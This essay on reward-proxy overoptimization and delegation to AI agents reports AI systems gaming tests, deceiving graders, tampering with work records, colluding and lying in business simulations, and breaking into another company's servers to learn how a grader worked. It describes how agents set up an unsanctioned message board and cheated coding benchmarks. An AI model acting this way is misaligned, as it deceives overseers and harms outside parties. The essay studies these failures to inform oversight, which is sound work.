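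Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 and the reward there is 1.36. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further than the other method for the same gain, so the two cannot be compared by d. They look much more alike when optimization pressure is measured by the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers won within some range of lengths in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond that range.

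Contrary to Pan and colleagues' pattern, a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same d. Gao and colleagues had expected larger models to exploit the proxy sooner. They tentatively suggest that greater size mainly gave the model a better starting point. They tried only two sizes, but the result is a reason not to treat network size as a measure of optimization pressure.

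### Why the true goal turns

The curves alone don't explain why the decline starts where it does. The geometric account of Karwowski and colleagues, in which an agent slides along the limits it meets, can explain it.

Suppose an agent divides a day between two tasks, spending a share x on the first and y on the second. People value the result at G = x + 2y, while the agent's proxy is M = 2x + y. The agent starts idle and changes its plan in whatever direction raises M fastest, which adds two units of x for each unit of y. The day is full when x is 2/3 and y is 1/3, and by then G has risen from 0 to 1.33. To raise M further, the agent shifts time from the second task to the first until x is 1 and y is 0. This raises M from 1.67 to 2 but lowers G from 1.33 to 1.

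If the tasks did not compete for time and each could reach 1 independently, the same agent would raise x to 1 and then y, and G would rise to 3. Both cases have the same proxy and the same true goal, but the error in the proxy causes a loss only when the tasks compete for time.

Real problems have many such limits. Each limit the agent meets turns it further from the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so the proxy rises less with each step, and each turn could be the one where the true goal starts to fall. This is why harder optimization is riskier and why a proxy closer to the true goal fails less often. Karwowski and colleagues also found milder declines for short-sighted agents, which give less weight to later rewards.

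### How much power a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data made overoptimization less severe, but they could not find a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026. Let M̂ be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K the divergence budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the base policy that the AI may use. The achievable gain in the true goal then grows roughly as

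√(min{log M̂, K})

The argument treats an AI's possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M̂ comparisons involve at most 2M̂ answers, and they reveal nothing about the rest. If only a fraction p of all answers suits a given question, about 2pM̂ of the compared answers are any use. The best of m normal draws is typically about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so a small set of comparisons limits the gain however hard the AI searches. The divergence budget imposes a limit of the same form, because staying close to the base policy is roughly like choosing from only e^K answers. Together these give a maximum gain of

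σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM̂)})

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and a large budget, the gain is at most 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and at most 4.5 with a million. A hundredfold increase in data therefore raises the maximum gain by little more than a third.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then had a language model write 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, used each proxy to choose from larger and larger sets of these answers, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M̂ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M̂ and 57.1% for M̂ itself.

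The evidence for the square root is weaker than these figures make it seem. For the smallest proxy, log M̂ without the square root did nearly as well, at 99.0%, and it did very slightly better than the square-root formula when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. Over this range of data, the two formulas have almost the same shape. The square root has a clearer advantage for the larger proxies, which were trained on noiseless comparisons. The experiment does establish that returns to data diminish very steeply.

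In practice, K should grow in step with log(pM̂). Under best-of-n, having ten times as many comparisons justifies choosing from about ten times as many answers. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' law guarantees only that some level of optimization helps. The rule for K also gives an estimate of how that level rises with knowledge of the goal.

However, the theorem does not explain why exceeding the level does harm. In its proof, the proxy gives each answer its average true value given the comparisons, so it never overrates unfamiliar answers as a group. Extra power is then wasted, but it doesn't lower the true value achieved. Real reward models can give much too high a score to answers unlike any in their training data.

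Giving an AI new kinds of authority could lower the fraction p, because many of the old comparisons would have no bearing on the new options. Aouad and colleagues do not apply p this way. If p fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, a million comparisons would support a gain of only 1.5 standard deviations instead of 4.5. The AI's owners might then need new comparisons before it could use its new options well, however many old ones they had.

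The timing of the comparisons may matter too. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each, Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### Whether stronger language models exploit flawed tests more

A programming test is a proxy for working software. Tests of recent models have given mixed results on whether reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. Wang and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why it would.

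In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty test, so a model could pass only by cheating. On 349 tasks from real software projects with one altered test each, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time and its older o3 39%. Among Anthropic's models, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated 70% of the time, more than Opus 4.1 at 54% or Sonnet 4 at 48%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally cheat more, with the Claude models as a partial exception.

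The instructions had a larger effect than the choice of model. On a set of shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one. Wording can change how a model interprets its task, so a study of optimization power has to keep the wording fixed.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) compared successive generations of models. It examined passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of tasks from real software projects, for evidence of deliberate cheating. A common method was to find the reference solution in the project's saved history. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which each model cheated.

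| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Cheating rises with capability in the first two columns, but the last column shows that a newer model can cheat far less. Part of Anthropic's drop comes from the choice of tasks, since the sample includes only tasks a model passed, and a model that stops cheating may fail some of them. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to project histories or the internet, so they treat these comparisons as descriptive.

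Even a perfectly controlled comparison of model generations would not isolate the effect of power, because developers change a model's training along with its capability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly to imitate example answers exploited shortcuts 0.6% of the time, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning on a flawed reward raised the hacking rate of the model Qwen3-8B from 3% to 17%. Reinforcement learning makes models better at their tasks, but it also teaches them what to pursue, and these experiments don't separate the two effects.

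*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between coding agents' scores on tests they could see and on hidden tests that checked whether the same features worked together. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller. Larger projects had larger gaps. The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. More searching did not reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. But a clumsy program written with no intent to cheat would also fail the hidden tests, so the gap partly reflects lack of skill, which may be why it was smaller for stronger models.

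The effect of difficulty also depends on the test. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), more models tended to try cheating on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found instead that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. These results may be compatible, because difficulty makes honest work less attractive only when honest work can succeed. On an impossible task, difficulty may just make cheating harder.

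The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability rose. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute warned that the consequences could still grow as models become more capable. Even if a model's rate of cheating stays at one task in ten, it does more damage if it can cheat in more harmful ways.

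Cheating can also distort measurements of capability. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete 50% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

### Changing only what a model may do

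Most of these experiments vary how well an AI searches. A few hold the model fixed and vary its permissions, which is closer to the example of the hospital that hands over its admissions desk. Zhong and colleagues compared models that could edit the tests, only read them, or not see them at all. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero but also made models worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped models from cheating by editing them. This worked especially well on Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but less well on models that used other methods. For example, GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass.

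In one of Thaman's cases, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. Instead, it found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps. When Thaman removed access to the folder containing that file, o3 did the work honestly. Across the benchmark, such restrictions cut the rate of exploitation by 88% without lowering the rate of success. The same model with the same instructions behaved better when it had fewer options, much as the account based on reach predicts.

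A model may also need time to discover what it can do with its options. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games that contained a planted loophole. They often played several games before using it, and once they had, they almost always used it again. A short trial could have ended before the models found the loophole.

These experiments extend the AI's reach only slightly, and the only harm is a false score. No experiment in this section gives an AI control over something people depend on and then measures how those people fare. A formula, a hidden set of tests or another model usually stands in for the true goal, and any of these can be wrong. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a "gold" model as the true goal. They report the answers their proxy model rated highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidates,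 the top answer was "A sponge". Among a hundred, it was a description of a tornado, which the gold model rated much lower. Among 30,000, it was a remark about potholes damaging roads, which the gold model rated above the sponge.

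## What AI agents with wide access have done

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how OpenAI was grading their test. Unlike the controlled experiments, cases like this have real consequences. But capability, training and access all vary at once, so it is harder to tell what caused the behavior.

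### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures skill at attacking software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. The instructions ruled out every other method. The test's creators estimate that the intended flaw can't be used to get the flag in 30–40% of the programs, so agents given those programs could pass only by cheating.

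OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and a large archive of messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

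The agents downloaded software from one shared internal service. Some that were looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of other agents there and turned the service into a message board. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds worked on ways to deceive this grader. Some hoped to find records of other test runs at Hugging Face that would reveal how the grader worked, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

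The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI did not use a grader that read their records, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

### Whether the agents' values had to change

The agents' values need not have changed for any of this to happen. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed during test runs like these, and the agents were pursuing a passing score from the start. Access to the shared service, the internet and one another gave them more ways to pursue it. They were able to communicate and to reach Hugging Face, though OpenAI had never permitted either.

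The best evidence that agents' options affect their behavior comes from the morning of July 11, when one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the message board had taken part in the attack, but the share soon passed 90%. The agents' networks and original instructions had not changed, but an attack that had looked speculative now looked likely to succeed.

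New agents also arrived that day, and some agents were recruiting others and assigning them work. Agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some of the increase may therefore have come from agents going along with a group that had already decided what to do.

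One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also host the programs the agents had to attack. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had reason to continue.

A desire for a high score alone does not explain why some agents ran experiments for the group that risked ruining their own tasks. Recruiters argued that these agents had nothing to lose, because the grader would disqualify them anyway for having seen a flag. That explains why they risked little by helping, but not why they wanted to help. Their objective may have included the success of other agents, or they may have cooperated out of habit without comparing outcomes.

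At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts also considered tampering with the record of their work, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader, never about fooling people. But a falsified record would also mislead people, so an AI can become harder to oversee without intending to escape oversight.

The agents could do more together than any of them could alone. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of what the group did, even if it had run for a very long time. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this, even if the test had measured its skill and permissions perfectly.

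The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. They also could not run the research model themselves, so they could not test its motives directly.

### Businesses told to maximize profit

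Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, has studied a more ordinary objective. In its Vending-Bench, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model buys stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers over a simulated year, and the main score is an average over five runs. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

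In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organized a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May, lists similar conduct by Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including false claims to have paid refunds. Opus 4.8's only such conduct was price-fixing, which it did less often. The trend reversed in June, when, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 invented a competing offer to get a better price from a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

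In the summer, Opus 5 went further by starting a wholesale business nobody had asked for and offering its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Wholesaling gave it influence over prices at machines it did not run, so it was extending its reach to earn more. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in an Arena contest between three models, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one.

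The number of broken agreements is a better measure of dishonesty towards rivals than of harm to the public. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. This betrayed its rivals, but customers paid less than they would have if everyone had kept the agreement.

The instructions in these simulations give the agents a proxy objective. A real business owner would want profit without fraud, but the instructions mention only profit. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that Harvard Business School researchers also found a "broad pattern" of misconduct among agents told to maximize a simulated vending business's profits for a year.

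Access determines which kinds of misconduct are possible. A model that runs the only machine can cheat suppliers and customers, but it has no competitors to form a cartel with. The Arena adds competitors and lets models write to them, and several models did so to fix prices. Competition also puts more pressure on a model's profits, so the two versions differ in more than permissions.

Access alone does not explain why models behave differently. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had the same task and much the same opportunities, yet Opus 4.8 behaved better. According to a summary by dataqbs (2026), GPT-5.5 won a contest with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 deceived both suppliers and customers. Models evidently differ in how strongly they avoid lying or colluding, or in how they interpret an instruction to maximize profit.

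It is also unclear how much the misconduct increased earnings. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and set a record average balance of $11,182, but GPT-5.5 won its contest without such tactics. Opus 4.8 may have earned less than its predecessors because it was more honest, or because it forgot more. Andon Labs noticed that, on its highest setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often.

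A model might also treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is acceptable. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can. TechFeed notes that five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings can be true if the model behaves differently in an audit and in a contest for profit.

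Evidence from real shops is much thinner. In mid-2025 Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco in a trial called Project Vend, and IntuitionLabs reports that it lost money at first through an ill-judged discount scheme and other mistakes. Later changes to the model, its instructions, its tools and the division of roles happened at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines with total sales of just over $14,000, too little for even an agent determined to cheat to have done much harm.

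### Cases where only access changed

No published Vending-Bench comparison adds or removes a single permission while keeping the model and task the same. The closest evidence still comes from controlled experiments on coding tasks, where o3 stopped copying the grader's answers once it could no longer open the folder that held them.

The Hugging Face case allows two partial comparisons besides the change on July 11. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never used the main message board, although they ran on the same few models as those that did. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The agents therefore behaved differently largely because of their circumstances. Those that never used the board were not necessarily honest, since the shared service also held millions of entries that seemed related to cheating but not to communication.

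The other comparison came about by accident. In June, agents had already used the shared service to leave messages. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased those messages. The new tests began the next evening, and within a day agents were using the service to communicate again. The agent that founded the main board did not know of any earlier one. Similar agents with similar access had independently done the same thing, so the behavior was not peculiar to one agent. But a disposition that all of them had acquired in training would produce the same result.

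Wide access can also reveal values that have little to do with the assigned objective. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated cases of AI agents sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. An agent that coaches a whistleblower may be acting on a view of right and wrong that it could not act on with less access. It is unlikely to be pursuing its employer's narrow objective too hard.

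### Whether training taught the models to seek reward

The July agents might have cared about grading because training taught them to. In that case, the important change happened in the network before anyone gave it access. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models care about grading. This is hard to observe because a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior.

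The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, then trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how an AI acts on them, so the copies had no example to imitate. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

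| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing raised the odds of a broken promise about twofold for the early version and about 68-fold for the late version.

Højmark and colleagues checked whether later models simply absorbed the documents better. They used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set it against users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed little over training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the models had become more responsive to graders in particular.

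These were coding tasks, the trend was stronger in some than in others, and the versions tested had not had the safety training that a released model gets. The effect also may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo and o3 were trained differently, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the Olmo result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

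### Why such a trait would spread

A trait can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it, provided it tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. In the simplest case, training repeats each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward. The change in a trait's frequency after one round is then

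covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include reasoning about what the grader will check, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 and the average reward is 0.52, so the trait's frequency rises by 0.016 / 0.52, or about 3 percentage points, to 23%. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches 61% after ten rounds and 91% after twenty. The trait can't spread if no attempt shows it to begin with. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking* found the same pattern. A trait with no effect on reward became more common when it was positively correlated with a rewarded quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

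Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which breaks down the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in only one of a hundred environments is reinforced only there, while attention to the grader can be reinforced in all of them. Developers who add variety to make their models more broadly useful may therefore also strengthen reward seeking.

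### Training and access together

Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" to mean behavior that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The July agents' conduct fits this definition, because they did an enormous amount of work due to a false belief about their grader. If they had believed that only the flag counted, they could have submitted it and stopped.

Training could explain why the agents cared so much about the grader, while access explains how that concern led them to another company's servers. An agent with the same concern but no network connection might have done nothing worse than rig a test result. On this reading, training gave the agents a proxy, and wider options made it more harmful without further changing their values. Training may also have taught them the behavior itself. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has disclosed that agents were using unsanctioned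 message boards during training from May onward. If cheating through those boards earned reward, the agents may have been repeating something that had worked before rather than discovering it through new options.

Their investigation did not cover how the conduct arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have enough access to trace misbehavior like this to particular training runs.

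The cases are strong evidence that current agents will use harmful options in pursuit of a narrow objective, including options their developers did not know the agents had. They are much weaker evidence that an agent which behaves well with little authority will behave badly with more. Nobody had first observed the July agents behaving well without the shared service, and the agents running businesses in Vending-Bench had all their powers from the start. Comparing older agents with newer ones does not isolate the effect of authority, because their training and tools also differ.

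To separate these causes, developers could run an early and a late version of one model on the same impossible tasks, each with and without a channel to other agents. If both versions attacked outsiders only when they had the channel, access would be the main cause. If only the late version attacked, and only with the channel, the harm would depend on both training and access. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 includes all four combinations.

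## How much authority to grant, and what a trial under limited power can show

Organizations that use AI agents can't wait for such experiments before deciding what each agent may do. Economists have long studied a similar decision, in which an employer (the principal) sets limits for a subordinate (the agent) who knows more about the job but wants a slightly different result. Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply this theory to AI in *Aligned with Whom?*. They point out that an agent needs freedom to use its better knowledge, but that the same freedom causes problems when the agent is misaligned.

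### The best limit on a biased agent

Suppose the hospital AI decides how much to spend each week on temporary nurses. The right amount, as a share of the largest useful budget, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI can observe the right amount, but the city can't. The AI always aims to spend b more than the right amount, and the city's loss is the square of the difference between what the AI spends and the right amount.

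An AI with full discretion overspends by b every week, so the loss is b². If the AI has no discretion, the city does best by spending 0.5 every week, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The city can also set a cap, c, and let the AI choose freely below it. The cap binds when the right amount is above c − b. Moving the cap slightly changes spending only in the weeks when it binds, so the best cap equals the average right amount in those weeks. That average is halfway between c − b and 1, which gives

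c = (c − b + 1)/2, so c = 1 − b

The AI then overspends by b in a share 1 − 2b of weeks. In the remaining 2b, the right amount lies within b of the cap on either side, and the average squared error is b²/3. The total loss is

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3

| AI's bias b | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
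| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the best cap reduces the city's loss by only 13% compared with full discretion, while allowing no discretion makes the loss eight times as large. Full discretion remains better than none until the bias reaches about 0.29. At 0.5, the AI would spend the full capped amount every week under the best cap, so the cap leaves it no discretion.

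A cap is the best possible rule in this example, but *Random Cap* (Jia 2026) shows that this depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose the right amount is 0.4 in half the weeks and 0.9 in the rest. If the city permits only those two amounts, an AI with a bias of 0.1, which would otherwise spend 0.5 or 1, picks the nearer permitted amount and is right every time. The best cap, 0.9, still lets it overspend in the weeks when 0.4 is right, at an average loss of 0.005 across all weeks.

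A city that is new to the problem may not know how often each situation arises. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, look for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst situation. If the bias b is at most 0.5, no fixed set of permitted amounts beats full discretion by this standard, but the principal can do better by partly randomizing the limits. The best rule always offers one low default amount, never offers the amounts just above it, and sometimes offers a higher range with randomly drawn ends. The agent will therefore leave the default only when it wants considerably more. This rule lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.17 for a bias of 0.5, but by only about a hundredth of one percent for a bias of 0.1, so a city worried about the worst case has almost nothing to gain from restricting a slightly biased AI.

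### When the bias grows

Full discretion does little harm in these examples because the AI overspends by the same amount in every situation. In extremal Goodhart, the error grows as the AI moves further from familiar cases. The table compares an AI that always overspends by 0.1 with one that overspends by a tenth of the square of the right amount. The city first lets each AI handle needs between 0 and 1, then needs between 0 and 10.

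| Range of the right amount | Constant bias, full discretion | Growing bias, full discretion | Growing bias, best cap | No discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0012 | 0.083 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.01 | 20 | 1.67 | 8.33 |

When the bias is constant, a wider range makes discretion more valuable, because the loss from a fixed budget rises a hundredfold while the loss from the bias stays the same. When the bias grows, full discretion over the wider range is worse than none. A cap of 7.5 removes most of the damage, but the city can work out that cap only if it knows how the bias grows.

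If a city chose between the two AIs by testing them on needs between 0 and 1, it would pick the one with the growing bias, which does five times better in that range but 2,000 times worse over the wider range.

He and colleagues extend their model to biases that vary with the situation. If disagreement is small at the low end, the best rule can let the agent choose freely over a range of low amounts and limit the rest with a random cap. However, this assumes that the principal knows how the bias depends on the situation. In another version, the principal knows only the largest bias the agent could have, and the best rule is the same as for an agent with a constant bias of that size. The principal can therefore manage without knowing the exact bias if there is a trustworthy upper limit on it. There may be no such limit for an AI with a flawed objective and new kinds of options.

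### Values, accuracy and reach

The city also has to ask whether the benefit of the AI's knowledge outweighs the harm from its bias. Xu (2024) answers this question for yes-or-no decisions in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. Xu's agent is a human expert who works alongside an algorithm, but the argument applies equally to an AI agent.

Suppose the city wants to admit any patient whose chance of serious illness is above 40%, but the AI admits only those above 60%. Both would admit a patient whose estimated chance is 65%. If the AI has a test that moves the estimate to either 55% or 75%, it will turn the patient away at 55%, when the city would still admit them, so the city would be better off if the AI didn't have the test. A stronger test that moves the estimate to either 30% or 90% makes delegation worthwhile, because the city would agree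 with the AI's decision in both cases. Xu proves that delegation strictly helps only if the agent's information can move the estimate from below both thresholds to above both.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that whether to delegate to an agent depends on its reach (the actions available to it) as well as its values and accuracy. They distinguish delegating a particular kind of decision from universal delegation, in which the principal prefers to let the agent make every decision.

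Universal delegation is extremely demanding. If the agent shares the principal's values, she must fully trust its expectations, so that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects at least t too. If their values may differ, then once she knows the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must strictly prefer one option to another whenever she does. The proof is that if they disagreed about two options in some situation, one could construct a decision where the choice between them matters only in that situation. The agent would choose wrongly by her standards, so she would do better to decide for herself.

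The theorem assumes that such decisions can always be constructed, that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that it might choose either of two options it likes equally. It also doesn't measure how much damage a disagreement would do, so a disagreement over one dollar rules out universal delegation just as one with a city at stake does. An agent can therefore fail this test and still be safe to trust with every decision it will actually face.

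An agent can have much larger flaws and still be worth trusting with a narrower decision. In one of the paper's examples, the principal must accept or reject a bet on rain, which she thinks is 50% likely. The agent always puts the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes it is badly underconfident, and that rain is certain when it says 60% and impossible when it says 40%. She should let the agent decide whatever the stakes, because it will never do worse than she would on her own. But she could sometimes do better if she knew its forecast. If the bet costs 90 cents to win a dollar, the agent will turn it down at 60%, whereas she would take it.

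An agent with greater reach faces different decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each draws a random box from those they can reach and decides whether to open it. Alice can reach three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the −1.67 box closed and makes 0.67 on average. Bob can also reach boxes worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.90. Alice gains by delegating to Bob even if he charges her a fee of 1, which is a simple form of misalignment.

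Herrmann and colleagues note that reach can also make things much worse. If Bob has access to a sixth box worth −20 to Alice and wrongly thinks she would want it opened, her average falls to −1.75 before any fee. This figure assumes that Bob meets each box equally often, but an AI with wide reach can partly choose its situations, and one that overrates the sixth box would look for it. Their method can account for this only if the principal can predict which problems the AI will seek out.

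### What good conduct in a trial rules out

Suppose the city thinks there is a 50% chance that its new AI is fully aligned, a 30% chance that it is slightly misaligned and behaves badly only with options it doesn't have in the trial, and a 20% chance that it is crudely misaligned and visibly misbehaves in one task out of 100. The AI then completes 1,000 tasks without a fault. A crudely misaligned AI would do this about once in 23,000 trials, so the city can dismiss that possibility. The chance that the AI is aligned rises to 62.5%, but the chance that it is slightly misaligned also rises, to 37.5%. Another million faultless tasks would leave both figures almost unchanged.

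The trial was still worth running because it ruled out the AI most likely to cause trouble in the present job. The result gives the city good reason to let the AI that passed keep that job, but much weaker reason to give it more authority.

Herrmann and colleagues also consider a principal who learns by repeatedly trying both delegation and her own judgment. In their simulations, a standard learning method always settled on the better choice as long as the payoffs didn't vary too much. A rare disaster makes payoffs vary enormously. If one task in 1,000 ends in disaster, a trial of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of including no disasters, and a longer trial may reveal the risk only when a disaster happens. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise.

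### Low error in training and high regret afterward

Checking the AI's objective rather than its conduct does not necessarily get around this. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a proxy can agree closely with the true goal on thousands of examples and still be unsafe to optimize.

They measure the error, ε, as the average gap between the learned reward and the true one over the training data, as a fraction of the true reward's full range. Suppose some course of conduct has high regret, and the situations it passes through make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward could match the true reward everywhere except in those situations, where it gives the maximum. Its average error would still be below ε, because those situations make up so little of the data. But the bad conduct would earn the maximum reward at every step,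 so no other conduct would score higher, and an AI that optimizes this reward perfectly may choose it.

If the data cover every possible situation, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But the required error can be extremely small when some situations are rare in the data. In the hospital, suppose one training example in 2,000 involves sending a dying patient home, and the proxy rates this as the best possible result when it is the worst. The average error is only 0.0005, but an AI that controls discharges would send dying patients home whenever it could.

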